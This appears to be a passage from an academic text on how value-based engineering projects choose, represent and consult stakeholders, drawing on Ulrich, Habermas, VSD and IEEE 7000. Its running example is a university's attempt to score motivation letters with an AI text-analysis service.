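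Reynolds used the questions to evaluate three participatory planning projects in Botswana, partly to find where they were less inclusive than they claimed. He and Ulrich later worked with Makushi communities in Guyana, who are affected by many land-use projects without being involved in them. Both cases concern natural resources, so they are only indirect evidence about software.

### Scoring motivation letters at a university

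Spiekermann describes a case she witnessed at a university that wanted to automate the processing of the thousands of motivation letters its admissions office received each year. The project sent every letter from one year to a text-analysis service run by a leading AI company. For each applicant, the service returned a motivation score and a profile based on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness. The project lead, a student, knew almost nothing about how the service calculated the scores, but eventually found out that its developers had trained it on Twitter data. Spiekermann thinks the results were probably "no more than senseless noise", and nobody had set up a way to check them. As far as she knows, the university dropped the idea.

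She names the applicants as direct stakeholders, and the ministry of education, the dean's admissions office and the professors as indirect ones. By the definition in her article with Winkler, the labels look partly reversed, since the admissions office would use the system and the applicants would mostly receive its judgement. Under D the labels don't affect anyone's right to take part, but they could matter in practice if a hurried team invited only its "direct" stakeholders.

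The table applies Ulrich's questions to the case. The middle column follows Spiekermann's account, and "apparently" marks inferences from it. The last column gives one possible set of answers, which applicants or staff might well dispute.

| Question | What was the case | What ought to be the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation** | | |
| Beneficiary | The admissions office | Applicants too |
| Purpose | To automate the processing of letters | To choose suitable students fairly |
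| Measure of improvement | Apparently, less time spent reading | Sound judgements about every group of applicants |
| **Power** | | |
| Decision-maker | The university, with a student leading the project | A body that has to justify the result to applicants |
| Resources under its control | The letters, and the choice of service | Also a right to inspect the service |
| Conditions outside its control | The algorithm and the training data | An independent appeal |
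| **Knowledge** | | |
| Expert | The AI company | Experienced readers of letters, and applicants |
| Expertise | Text analysis learned from Twitter | Knowledge of how different applicants write |
| Guarantor of success | Apparently, the company's reputation | A comparison with independent human readings |
| **Legitimation** | | |
| Witness for the uninvolved | Apparently nobody | People who can speak for rejected and past applicants |
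| Emancipation | Apparently, no way to refuse | A human reading on request, without penalty |
| Worldview | Motivation is something a machine can measure | Room for the view that a letter deserves a human reader |

Spiekermann's own list covers the people a sensible team would think of within ten minutes. Working through the questions brings up several more groups:

- Past applicants. The letters were a resource that the university controlled, and it had already sent a full year of them to an outside company. Their authors were affected before any consultation could have begun.
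- People who appear in the letters. An applicant may explain her interest in medicine by describing her brother's illness. The brother never applied for anything.
- Twitter users. The question about expertise leads to the people whose posts trained the service. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, use "secondary stakeholders" for people like these, who influence AI systems without having any direct contract with them.
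- Applicants who write unusually. Somebody with dyslexia, or writing in a third language, might get a low score for reasons unrelated to motivation.
- People who never apply. Some might stay away if they knew that software would assess their personality.
- Staff who read the letters, and teachers who help school-leavers write them. The readers could lose work, and the teachers might start coaching students to please the software.

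Under the universalization principle (U), applicants to other universities also have a stake in the rule, because (U) concerns what happens when everyone follows a norm. An applicant whom the service scores wrongly can try another university if only one uses it, but the same error could shut her out everywhere if they all do.

The applicants the university rejects have the most to lose from a bad score, and they are unlikely to have a union to represent them. The most likely mistake would be to ask the students' union instead, because it is easy to find and seems to represent students, even though all its members were admitted.

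### What the questions leave open

Ulrich and Reynolds warn against using the twelve questions to fix a project's boundaries, which they say is a common misunderstanding. Answering the questions shows that a choice is selective and whom it disadvantages, but it doesn't produce a correct list of stakeholders. Nor can it settle whether the brother in the letter needs an invitation or only a promise that nobody will analyse what his sister wrote about him.

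Ulrich (2022) calls the final choice of boundaries a matter of legitimacy rather than validity, and leaves it to democratic decision-making. In a city or a public university, a council or an elected senate could make that choice. A start-up has no such body, so the choice goes back to the managers whose assumptions the questions were supposed to challenge. This is a serious gap for VBE, which is mostly for companies. Yetim adds that existing power relations and people's unwillingness to debate their assumptions in public can also limit the exercise.

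The method still pressures decision-makers to defend their choices. A company could increase that pressure by publishing its list of stakeholders and its reasons for leaving groups out, and by letting anyone dispute the list before the workshops begin. This would not make the company democratic, but the brother, or someone who thought of him, could object.

### Who may speak for the people affected

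A workshop has perhaps twenty seats, so most people on the list will take part only through a representative. Spiekermann and Winkler require an extended group of representatives for both direct and indirect stakeholders. Following VSD, they look for critics of the system, representatives of the target market, and those who draw attention to minorities, such as non-governmental organizations (NGOs). If a company plans to launch abroad, they recommend including representatives from each region. Including critics is also part of one of Spiekermann's ten principles, and she regards a team's reluctance to face them as a sign that it may have something to hide.

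The rule about critics is probably the most useful of these, since a company would otherwise tend to invite its supporters. But the company still chooses the critics and could pick mild ones. None of these rules requires the people represented to choose or even know their representative.

A representative without the affected people's authority can tell a project what is wrong with a proposal but can't accept it for them. Anybody may point out that the software penalizes dyslexic applicants, because an argument is equally good whoever makes it. But Habermas's discourse principle (D) requires the approval of the affected people themselves.

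| Who fills the seat | Who authorized the speaker | Whose assent is real | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO or association | Its members, board or funders | Members who voted on the question | People with no organization |
| Randomly selected person | Nobody | The speaker's own | Small groups, and people not on the register |
| Volunteer | Nobody | The speaker's own | People without time, confidence or news of the invitation |
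| Advocate for a child | Parents, a court or the law | The child's, if old enough to understand | Children whose interests differ from their parents' |
| Advocate for future people or animals | Whoever created the post | Nobody's among those represented | Everyone represented |

NGOs differ in whether they can show that the people they represent agree. An association of dyslexic students could describe the scoring plan to its members, hold a vote and report the result, which would be real assent from those who voted yes. A digital rights group that campaigns for Twitter users has probably never consulted most of them, so its agreement would only be a guess about theirs, though it may know more about training data than anyone else in the room.

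Random selection prevents the company from picking people it likes, but it doesn't give the people selected authority to speak for anyone but themselves. It also often misses small minorities. If one applicant in a hundred has a condition that the software misreads, a random panel of 20 will include no such person about 82 percent of the time, and a panel of 100 will include none about 37 percent of the time. The university would have to reserve seats for them. Random selection also requires a register to draw from, and none exists for people who decided not to apply.

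Volunteers are easier to find, and they care about the subject. Ajmani and colleagues advertised in researchers' chat groups, on activists' mailing lists and in forums for online moderators. From those who replied, they selected three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. This kept any one role from dominating, but people who never saw the notice had no chance to take part. Such a sample is acceptable for interviews that explore people's experiences, but it would be weak evidence that Twitter users in general accept a rule about their posts.

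Even a participant's own consent may mean little. Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder on which people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have real influence over the outcome. An applicant who ticked a box allowing "automated processing" probably wasn't informed, and so could not consent in this sense.

People who can't speak for themselves must be represented by advocates, but many children can speak for themselves. A 17-year-old applicant can say whether she wants software to judge her personality, and a project that hears only from her parents substitutes their answer for hers. An advocate for a baby has to presume the baby's assent, but the child may later reject the decision. It would help if the project recorded its reasons and agreed to reconsider them if that happens.

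Future people can't correct their advocates before a decision is made. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th Century*, describes a "presentist bias" in democracy, which reflects only the preferences of people alive today although later generations will bear many of the burdens. Spiekermann and Winkler count future generations as indirect stakeholders, along with animals and nature. Lagerspetz accepts that a spokesperson for the unborn might lead to morally better decisions but denies that this is participation, because the unborn can't authorize anyone. Under D their assent remains hypothetical, and an advocate can at most look for reasons they would have for refusing. Animals can't approve a norm even in principle, so their advocate has to argue from what harms them.

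In the admissions case, the university's most important step would have been to consult stakeholders before it sent the letters. It could have drawn names at random from the previous year's rejected applicants, reserved seats for people who write in a second language or have dyslexia, and asked a school students' organization about those who had yet to apply. It could also have invited a digital rights group to raise objections on behalf of Twitter users, while recording that nobody had obtained those users' consent.

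## How the dialogue has to be run

Suppose the university had invited all these people to a workshop about scoring motivation letters: several rejected applicants (one of them dyslexic), a digital rights campaigner, two staff members who read the letters, the dean who employs them, and a representative of the AI company. Habermas's rules of argument give them all the same right to speak, question and object. But the dean decides on the staff's contracts, only the company's representative knows the product, and some of the applicants want to apply again next year. The organizer has to keep these differences in power and knowledge from deciding the outcome.

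### Six conditions in a workshop

Participants can have an equal chance to speak without speaking for equal lengths of time, since an applicant may need only two minutes to say all she wants to. The organizers should worry if the same three people open every topic, or if the group ignores an applicant's point until the dean repeats it. They can check by counting turns and interruptions. One remedy on Mingers's list of methods is the nominal group technique, in which people write down their ideas alone and then read them out in turn before anyone discusses them. The university could also pay applicants for their time and travel and offer childcare, since people who can't come have no chance to speak.

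Participants must be free to question anything, including whether the university should score letters in the first place. An agenda of only "how" questions prevents this, as does a chair who postpones every awkward objection. A prototype can have the same effect, because it offers one solution to a problem that some people may not think exists. Pols (2016) reports in *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?* that research on deliberation suggests showing people several designs based on different views of the problem. At the university, one option could be to hire more readers. The discussion of purpose must also be able to affect the decision. In theory, VBE allows for this, since one of Spiekermann's principles is that companies should be willing to drop a system on ethical grounds.

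Pressure is hard to detect because people under pressure often seem to agree. The organizers might notice that the staff never contradict the dean, or that they raise their objections only in the corridor afterwards. The staff should therefore meet without the dean first. Mingers also recommends software that lets people respond anonymously. Anonymous written comments are more useful than anonymous votes, because a vote shows only that somebody objects, and the others need to know the reason before they can answer it. The university could promise the applicants in writing that the admissions office won't learn who said what. It should pay them the same amount whatever they say, even if they walk out.

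Sincerity requires more than not lying. Tuikka, Koskinen and Kimppa (2022), in *Habermasian Discourse on the Digitalisation of Governmental Services*, point out that people can be truthful and still steer a discussion towards their own ends. If the dean has already signed a contract with the AI company, everything the dean says about the benefits of scoring may be true, but the dean isn't looking for agreement. Other participants might find out only when they see a launch date in a document. At the start, the organizers can ask everyone, beginning with the university, what they stand to gain and what they have already decided. Tuikka and colleagues also suggest that participants agree on rules beforehand. Koskinen tried this in workshops on managing consent for the use of public-sector data, and people seemed more open as a result.

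Participants have adequate information when they understand a proposal well enough to find fault with it. A plain-language briefing, sent a week ahead, would explain what the service does with a letter, what data its developers trained it on and how often it is wrong. If only the company's representative can answer a question, everyone else depends on someone with a stake in the answer. The university could therefore pay for an expert the applicants choose, much as citizens' juries can call their own witnesses. Confidentiality will sometimes limit what a company can share. In the actual admissions project, the person in charge hardly knew how the service worked, so nobody could have written an adequate briefing. The university would have had to find out more before asking anyone to agree.

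Time is always limited, and Mingers leaves it to the participants to judge whether they have reached enough agreement. A chair who announces a consensus because the meeting has run out of time takes that judgement away from them. Two short meetings are usually better than one long one, because representatives can consult the people they speak for in between. A written record of reasons keeps unresolved objections from being forgotten after the meeting. Spiekermann and Winkler want the Value Register to note which stakeholders took part and where they agreed and disagreed. Participants should be able to correct this record before management acts on it.

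### The Value Lead and neutrality

In a project that follows IEEE 7000, the Value Lead guides these discussions. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, Value Leads need to know moral philosophy, the technical side of values such as privacy, and system development. They also have to keep ready-made lists of values from influencing what people say. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate this with two groups of students who examined a system for tracking the location of older customers in a fashion shop. The group that had read a list of values named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. The other group, which had visited the shop and talked to customers instead, chose helpfulness, because the system could bring staff to a customer who needed them. Since the groups differed in two ways, the visit may explain the result better than the list does. Either way, how the discussion was prepared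 probably affected its outcome.

Value Leads also interpret what people say. In their earlier article, Spiekermann and Winkler describe a stakeholder who worried that patients might lie in a video consultation to get a sick note, and that the service would encourage a lack of accountability. The "value expert", their term for the role at the time, recorded both honesty and accountability, although the speaker had named only accountability. Spiekermann and Winkler advise these experts to trust their own judgement about which values are central and then confirm the result with stakeholder representatives. This confirmation is essential because a Value Lead could otherwise turn "I don't want a machine to judge me" into a request for a more accurate machine.

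The same article describes the value expert as "a new kind of employee", but an employee may not be able to be neutral. Tuikka and colleagues want facilitators who favour none of the main stakeholder groups and who intervene when they notice a hidden agenda. An employee can share out speaking time fairly. She will find it much harder to tell her own managing director, in front of guests, that he is concealing something, and the guests can't know whether she would. She could probably chair a discussion of how to store letters securely, but she shouldn't chair one about whether to build the system at all, because her employer has a large stake in the answer.

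Outsiders aren't automatically neutral either, since a consultant may hope the company will hire her again. A sensible arrangement would be an outside facilitator whom the stakeholder representatives can reject, with the Value Lead present to explain the technology and relay the results to the engineers. An employee is well suited to relaying the results because she will still be at the company when the engineers start building.

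### Methods and software for the discussion

Ulrich, who devised the boundary questions, considers discourse ethics too impractical. Mingers agrees that it is too idealistic as it stands, but thinks that operational research, the discipline that helps organizations make decisions, can supply the practical methods it lacks. Besides facilitators and anonymous responses, he recommends pictures and structured procedures. Participants might draw a situation as they see it, because many people find it hard to put a complicated view into words. In a procedure called strategic assumption surfacing and testing, the organizers form groups that disagree as much as possible, so that each group has to uncover its assumptions. At the university, supporters and opponents of scoring would both have to explain what they think motivation is and how a letter reveals it. Mingers acknowledged in 2010 that no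 studies had tested whether these techniques bring a meeting closer to the ideal speech situation.

Mingers would also have a project look for moral concerns from the beginning, which is safer because the people who have them may not be taking part in the dialogue. Habermas, as Mingers reads him, lets people treat a question as pragmatic until somebody raises a moral concern.

Elsewhere he makes the standard easier to meet. He argues that discourse ethics is mainly about values rather than interests, so closing a factory isn't immoral just because it leaves some people worse off, provided the company does it fairly and justifiably. The conclusion may be right, but the universalization principle (U) explicitly covers each person's interests. The workers' losses therefore belong in the discussion, and the workers would have to be able to accept the rule that allows the closure.

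Yetim offers sets of questions for the three kinds of practical discourse. Applied to the admissions case, they would include:

- Pragmatic: Will scoring the letters achieve our goal? Is there another way to achieve it? Does scoring have a side effect that harms the value we wanted to promote?
- Ethical: What do we mean by motivation? Is it worth promoting? Which other values conflict with it?
- Moral: Would the rule have negative consequences for anyone's values? Would different rules for different groups be good for all? Is there another rule that could be?

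When a conflict of values interrupts a pragmatic discussion, Yetim gives participants three ways to continue. They can decide which value matters more to them, ask whether everyone could accept several versions of the design, or look for a single rule that is fair even though the conflict remains. They record their answers and reasons so that people who join later can see why a particular feature was chosen.

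Yetim also wants participants to discuss the discussion itself, which he calls meta-communication. Before they start, they agree on how they will communicate and which tools they will use. An applicant who stammers could then ask to make her case in writing. Yetim built the idea into a program called DISCURSIUM, in which people can challenge a piece of information or a function because they find it unclear, irrelevant, untrue or wrong. The program matches each kind of complaint to a kind of discussion. For example, a complaint about jargon leads to a discussion of meaning, and a complaint about unfairness leads to a moral discussion.

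Yetim would also build such a facility into the finished product, and compares it to Wikipedia, where readers can discuss each article. Users could then dispute the values in a system and perhaps change its settings, for instance to favor freedom over security. To show how his proposals might work, Yetim went back to a published project on browser cookies and set out what stakeholders could have discussed, such as who decides what information a website must disclose. The example is hypothetical, so it can't show whether people would join in. Built-in discussion also does little for people who never use the system, such as rejected applicants, who don't log in to the software that scored them. The university would have to invite their comments in the rejection letter.

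These methods require an organization willing to arrange a consultation. For situations without one, the philosopher William Rehg's 2015 article *Discourse ethics for computer ethics* offers a practical guide to what he calls "engaged dialogical reflection", in which people assess a technology by working through the perspectives and likely objections of others. An engineer whose employer refuses to hold a workshop could still do this. By Habermas's standard her conclusions wouldn't justify a norm, because the people affected haven't answered for themselves, but she could use them to decide which objections to raise and whom the company ought to ask.

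### Three conversations about social care in Finland

Tuikka and colleagues used Habermas's criteria to analyse real conversations about digital services. Finland was extending its national health data system to social care, and the researchers held three focus groups in 2016 and 2017, each lasting one to two hours. The first group had five parents of autistic children; the second had five social care professionals at a hospital, one of whom managed the other four; and the third had four members of a municipal disability service, including a manager. The researchers held a parallel event for the parents' children so that the parents could attend. One researcher led all three groups and began by explaining principles such as sincerity.

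The researchers then examined the conversations using a "staircase" adapted from Ulrich. Its three preconditions are the inclusion of stakeholders, sincerity, and openness about information and motives. The steps above them range from using clear language to reaching a shared solution.

The parents argued most openly. One said she felt unable to refuse a service because the authorities might refer her family to child welfare. Another told her this wasn't true, and a third said, "We have done it." The researchers took the heated tone as a sign of sincerity. They found sincerity less apparent among the professionals, who mostly agreed with each other. In the hospital group, they suspected that the manager's presence had made people careful about criticizing the organization. The organizers had separated the parents from the professionals, but they let managers join the same groups as their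 staff.

The hospital staff did disagree about email. One said she answered parents' unencrypted messages if the question wasn't too personal. A colleague replied that, strictly speaking, data protection law didn't allow this if the message revealed that the sender was a client. The first speaker answered that it doesn't feel good for a parent to get no reply. In Habermas's terms, they were arguing about how to apply two norms they both accepted. Most of the professionals favoured workarounds with other tools, and nobody proposed changing the email system, perhaps because they didn't see the focus group as a way to influence the system's design.

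The parents suggested more ideas for new services, including an online form that a parent and a professional could fill in together during a video call. Both sides seemed to favour digital applications for disability services.

Tuikka and colleagues suggest that people reach rational discourse more easily in a professional role than when they talk about their private lives, where strong feelings can get in the way. They also ask whether the professionals only appeared to succeed because they had kept their objections to themselves. This seems at least as likely, so calm is a poor measure of a workshop's success. But heated argument is also weak evidence of sincerity, since a quiet person may mean every word. The study is small, employers chose the professionals, and the organizers didn't ask any group to agree on a norm. It is therefore more useful for learning to notice problems in a discussion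 than for judging whether a project can meet Habermas's conditions.

### The advantage of confident speakers

Some people argue better than others, even with a good chair and no managers in the room. In the 1990s the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young objected that the usual norms of deliberation favour assertive, general and unemotional speech, a style that educated people learn and others often don't. A group can invite someone and still not take her seriously because of how she talks.

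The political scientist Lynn Sanders supported a similar objection in *Against Deliberation* (1997) with research on American juries. Jurors all have the same formal rights, but men and people of higher social status tended to talk more and were more likely to lead the jury. The critical theorist Nancy Fraser had argued in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that people can't set aside differences in status while they talk, and that pretending to do so usually helps the dominant group.

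Mingers concedes much of this. He writes that reasoned debate favours people with an advanced education or good rhetorical skills, and that marginalized groups may speak more emotionally when their livelihood is at stake. Equal speaking time wouldn't solve the problem, because the AI company's representative will probably use five minutes better than a nervous eighteen-year-old will.

Young and Sanders responded by widening the range of acceptable speech. Young wanted deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling, and Sanders proposed testimony, in which people tell the group about their own experience without having to show that it serves a common interest. Discourse ethics can accept much of this, because its rules already allow people to express attitudes, desires and needs. The political theorist John Dryzek later argued that deliberation should admit stories and rhetoric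 as long as they don't coerce anyone and connect a particular case to something more general. A dyslexic applicant might say that she spent three weeks on her letter and that the software wrongly treated her spelling as a sign of a lack of interest. Her story would give the others a reason to reject the rule.

Testimony is harder to question than an argument, because doubting it can sound like calling the speaker a liar. The Finnish parents found one way around this by answering one family's experience with another's. This didn't settle whether the mother's fear was justified, since one family may refuse a service safely while another gets into trouble. To settle that, the group would have needed to know how often a refusal leads to a referral.

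Fraser defended separate forums, which she called "subaltern counterpublics". Her example was the American feminist movement, whose journals, bookshops and conferences gave women terms such as "sexual harassment" for experiences that had been hard to discuss. In a design project, the rejected applicants could first meet on their own, discover that several had the same complaint and decide how to present it. Mingers mentions a related format, a focus group for people who share a characteristic, such as a visual impairment.

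Separate meetings can't replace a common one, however, because U requires people to accept a norm jointly after hearing how it would affect others. The Finnish groups had no input from one another, so the parents never heard the professionals' answer to the fear about child welfare. Tuikka and colleagues recommend separate sessions when the aim is to learn about one group's needs, and expect mixed sessions to need a more active facilitator.

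### Observing people instead of asking them

Some designers think that better meetings won't help because people don't say what they really want. Stakeholders may exaggerate their demands to gain an advantage, praise a product to please its designer, or sincerely predict that they will use something and then not use it. In 2013 the design group Afdeling Buitengewone Zaken proposed Hidden Design, a method that replaces deliberation with observation.

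In the method Pols describes, designers choose a social goal, build a prototype and work out which roles they will play. They introduce the prototype to a community as if it were a finished product, watch how people respond, and keep redesigning it behind the scenes while doing by hand whatever it can't yet do. When the technology and people's habits together achieve the goal, the designers hand over to a local manager or business. Designers have used the method to bring electricity to villages in India, after other procedures had failed, and to connect small shops in a Belgian village with their customers.

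The secrecy has some advantages, according to Pols. People who don't know that they are influencing a design have no reason to act strategically, and interest groups can't lobby. Where it is impolite to criticize a visitor's idea, villagers can leave the product unused instead. Even young children and animals, who can't take part in an argument, can affect the result by what they do.

Pols tests the method against Habermas's rules and finds that the designers themselves break the rule of sincerity. They ask the community to be honest while lying about what they are doing. They argue that the participants would otherwise deceive them. Pols leaves open whether that is true and whether it would justify the deception. For Habermas the deception is strategic action, because the designers get the result they want by concealing something. The possibility that some participants are insincere doesn't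 release the designers from the rules, let alone justify deceiving the sincere ones.

Disputing a statement also differs from disputing something that has already happened. If somebody says "We should drill for shale gas here", the neighbours can object before anything changes. Once the drilling has started, it may be too late. The first people to use a hidden prototype also shape it for everyone who comes later. Pols therefore considers the method unsuitable where the effects are hard to reverse.

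Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Villagers who ignore a new electricity grid may dislike that grid, or may not think they have an energy problem. Those who use it may feel they have no choice. Pols therefore warns designers not to assume that people accept a system just because it works.

Pols is too generous in suggesting that hiding the process should ensure that everyone can take part and that nobody coerces anyone. A person who switches on a lamp isn't taking part in an argument about electricity, and she can't say no to a decision if she doesn't know that somebody is making it. Habermas's discourse principle (D) requires that people approve of a norm as participants in a discussion, and watching them can't show whether they do.

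Pols concludes that Hidden Design can still be acceptable under strict conditions, many of them taken from psychologists' codes of ethics:

- Other methods have failed or aren't feasible, and the project promises considerable social value.
- The designers don't expect to cause physical pain or serious distress, and have a plan for dealing with harm.
- The people who bear the risks share in the benefits.
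- An independent expert reviews the plan.
- The designers tell people afterwards what happened and let them withdraw their data.

The British Psychological Society adds that an experiment shouldn't take place if people would be angry or distressed to learn of the deception. Rejected applicants would very likely be angry to learn that a university had secretly tested software on their real applications, so Hidden Design would fail this test in the admissions case.

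Designers can learn from people's behaviour without hiding anything. They could tell a group of volunteers about the project, watch them use a prototype with their consent, and then bring the observations to the next workshop. If everyone had said they would read the privacy notice and nobody did, the designers could ask them why. Some people would behave differently because they knew they were being watched, but the volunteers could explain what they had done and object to the designers' conclusions.

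## From stakeholders' values to design decisions

After the workshops, somebody has to turn what participants said into features that engineers can build. They group the remarks, decide which matter most and write requirements, and at each step they can substitute their own judgement for the participants'. Yetim examined how VSD projects deal with this by checking the published work against his four requirements for a design method: finding those affected, separating the types of question, reflecting on values in dialogue, and resolving conflicts justly.

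Yetim also found that design teams tended to settle the important ethical values themselves, during their conceptual studies. Stakeholders came in later, to comment on a prototype or answer a survey. Each formed an opinion alone and reported it to the researchers, so nobody heard anyone else's reasons or had to answer them. Yetim read articles about the projects rather than observing them, so some teams may have held discussions they didn't write up. But a discussion that changed a design would probably have appeared in an article about how the team handled values.

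### UrbanSim

UrbanSim, software for simulating urban growth, ought to have done better than most, because its designers drew on Habermas's theories of legitimation and communicative action, as Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005) say in *Informing public deliberation*. The program projects the effects of land-use and transport policies over 20 to 30 years and presents them as indicators, such as the population density of a neighbourhood or the ratio of car trips to bus trips. The designers built in the values they thought democratic planning needed, including fairness and accountability. Residents could then pick indicators that reflected their own values, such as walkable neighbourhoods, and compare alternative plans.

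Yetim considers UrbanSim a good example of deliberation if the project was designing the region's plan, because residents could use it to examine the long-term consequences of each option and argue about them. But residents had little influence if the project was designing the software, because the team had already chosen the values to build in.

People can compare plans only on the indicators they have. King County, which includes Seattle, was tracking five policy areas: land use, the economy, affordable housing, transport and the environment. *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy* (Friedman, Borning and colleagues, 2008) reports that when the county joined the project, UrbanSim had suitable indicators only for land use. A resident who cared most about affordable housing would have had no projection of it to use in comparing plans.

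Friedman and colleagues tried to give outsiders more influence. They invited the county's benchmark programme, an environmental group and an association of estate agents to explain on UrbanSim's website which indicators mattered and how to interpret them. The organizations could also recommend new indicators. The team kept the organizations' pages separate from the technical documentation, much as Washington State's voter pamphlet separates the description of a proposal from the arguments for and against it.

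This is an honest way to present advocacy, and readers get reasons from several sides. However, each organization only had to present its own view. The environmental group described the oil and farmland that urban sprawl uses and the emissions it causes, and the estate agents could write about housing opportunities without responding to those points. Friedman and colleagues considered it impractical to design every part of such a large system with all stakeholders as equals. That is probably true, but three organizations could have met to discuss which indicators to build next.

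### Value dams and flows

VSD researchers have a technique for choosing features when values conflict. It identifies "value dams", features or policies that even a small group strongly opposes, and "value flows", those that a large percentage of stakeholders want for value-related reasons. Miller, Friedman and colleagues developed the technique in 2007 while designing groupware for a company's employees to share computer code. The company's management didn't favour participatory design, so the team used a survey.

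At least 11% of respondents strongly agreed that logging searches would compromise their privacy, and the same was true of logging queries. The team treated both as dams and decided not to record who made searches or queries. 76% of respondents wanted the system to report how often others used their contributions, and 65% wanted it to report how their peers ranked their posts. The team therefore decided to report how often people used a piece of code and to include the rankings.

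Miller and colleagues defended the technique as a way to consider the rights of minorities, and it protects them better than a simple majority vote. But Yetim asks who sets the threshold and how. If a company with 1,000 employees set it at 11%, it could ignore 109 people with strong objections. A team that chose the threshold after seeing the results could keep almost any feature it liked. Discourse ethics can't supply a better percentage, because the universalization principle (U) concerns each individual. Whether an objection stops a feature should depend on whether the reason for it is good, whether one employee raises it or a hundred do.

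A survey can't distinguish between the two. Yetim points out that respondents may mean different things by privacy or misunderstand what a feature does, and that a discussion might have produced an alternative. Suppose a programmer objects to logging searches because her manager would see what she doesn't know. A colleague might reply that searches reveal which instructions are missing. They could propose that the system count searches by topic and discard the names, which would meet both concerns.

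The discussion might also have changed a popular feature, peer rankings. About a third of the respondents did not say they wanted them. Some may have been indifferent, but a new employee might have feared that a low rank would hurt her next appraisal. If the others had heard this, they might have agreed to rankings only on the condition that managers didn't use them to assess staff.

One clear advantage of the survey is that people can object without their manager knowing. A project could therefore keep it as a first step and discuss any dam before removing the feature. The technique also works outside surveys. *Co-design Tensions Between Parents, Children, and Researchers* applies it to disagreements among people designing a mobile health app together.

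### From three questions to a ranking in VBE

VBE has a more definite sequence, which begins with the project team and stakeholders answering the utilitarian, virtue ethics and duty ethics questions. According to *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (2023), a doctoral thesis by Spiekermann's co-author Winkler, the utilitarian question in IEEE 7000 is about what would happen "if everyone were to build and/or deploy" the system. Unlike U, a utilitarian test lets large gains for many people outweigh a serious loss for a few. For a region with its own philosophical or spiritual tradition, the team adds a fourth question from that tradition. Winkler doubts that young children or people who can't read could answer such questions, and suggests using other methods or a representative for them.

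The Value Lead then sorts the answers into clusters. If one patient wants to stay anonymous and another wants to control her health data, both answers go under the core value of privacy. Data protection law may then add further items to that cluster, such as a person's right to take her data to another provider.

One way to find the core values is to count how often people mention them, as Spiekermann and Winkler did in their telemedicine project. They warn that frequently mentioned values can hide more essential ones. Habermas would agree, since a harm that only one person has noticed may be reason enough to reject a rule.

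Executives and stakeholder representatives next rank the clusters by their importance to the organization. Spiekermann and Winkler list the seven criteria from IEEE 7000. In substance, they are:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and does no unnecessary harm.
2. The organization doesn't use people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking under their own personal maxims.
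4. The organization respects any ethical principles it has already stated.
5. It can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

Only the first criterion requires anyone outside the organization to agree, and Winkler finds it unclear how this would help a team rank one value above another. People also disagree about what is good for society. Some would welcome a map service that violates privacy if it helped the police catch criminals. The company itself determines how demanding the criteria about stated principles and the business mission are.

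Management has the final say on how values are ranked. In their 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler require companies to involve their leaders, but only recommend that leaders avoid "brute force" and obtain the "true consent" of stakeholder representatives. They give no procedure for when the representatives refuse. Laws and human rights agreements limit what leaders may choose, and executives have to endorse the priorities by name, which makes them accountable but doesn't give anyone else a vote. In the telemedicine project, the researchers advised the chief executive to put doctors' knowledge first, but he chose equality instead.

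The Value Lead also has a less visible power, because a concern left out of the core values is never ranked. Discourse ethics would require that stakeholders be able to see the full list of concerns and restore any that were left out.

### From a ranking to a requirement

The team translates each aspect of a core value into an ethical value requirement, which is a statement of what the organization or the system must do. In IEEE 7000's example of an airport body scanner, the core value is privacy, and one aspect of it is that the scanner should not expose passengers' figures. The ethical value requirement is that the system protect the privacy of body images. Engineers turn this into the technical requirement that the scanner display suspicious items on a generic outline of a body.

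Winkler thinks this is still too vague to build from, because engineers also need to know how much metal should trigger an alarm. A low threshold could mean that a traveller with an artificial hip is searched on every trip, so the people affected need a chance to discuss some of the numbers as well as the values. Spiekermann and Winkler partly provide for this. They recommend minimum thresholds, and warn that a company may later weaken its requirements unless it has agreed on the thresholds with stakeholders.

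People who agree on a value may disagree about the rule that follows from it. *Contested Technologies and Design for Values*, a study of the debate about shale gas, calls this a "fake consensus" and recommends that stakeholders discuss values and norms together. At the airport, everyone might rank privacy first, even though one passenger wants no scan at all and another objects only to a realistic image. If the workshop ended with the ranking, the engineers would settle this disagreement without knowing about it.

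Designers can also hide a conflict by rewording a norm. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (Kozlovski, 2022) describes the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's proposal for biofuels, which reduce greenhouse gas emissions but can raise food prices. If biofuels must not compete with food production, first-generation fuels fail. Van de Poel suggests requiring designers only to minimize this competition, which would allow second-generation fuels. This may be a sensible compromise, but it means some people will pay more for food. By Habermas's standard, designers can propose the new wording but can't accept it on those people's behalf.

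### Scheler and Habermas

VBE also ranks values in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Max Scheler thought that values form a natural hierarchy, and IEEE 7000 includes five rules based on that hierarchy. A value ranks higher the longer it endures, the less one can divide it, the less it rests on other values, the deeper the satisfaction it gives, and the less it depends on a particular person or thing. Happiness therefore ranks above convenience. In the telemedicine project, Spiekermann and Winkler ranked respect among doctors above the efficiency of a database, because one can always ask what efficiency is good for.

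On this view, values themselves don't conflict, although people may rank them wrongly. Winkler concludes that Scheler's values "do not need to be negotiated". In a passage Yetim quotes, Habermas objects that such theories turn values into "entities existing in themselves".

The disagreement between Scheler and Habermas matters in practice when a stakeholder dissents, for example by saying that convenience matters more than beauty in her life. If Scheler is right, she has failed to feel which value is higher, and a trained Value Lead might correct her. If Habermas is right, this is an ethical question about how she wants to live, which no expert can settle for her. Other people may challenge her reasons, but she may still reject their conclusion.

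A hierarchy of values also doesn't settle most design choices, because designs promote several values to different degrees. Kozlovski compares two nuclear reactors, one more secure and the other more sustainable. If the two values have no common scale, it may be that neither reactor is better, yet they aren't equally good. A team that knew which value ranked higher would still have to decide whether a small gain in it justified a large loss in the other.

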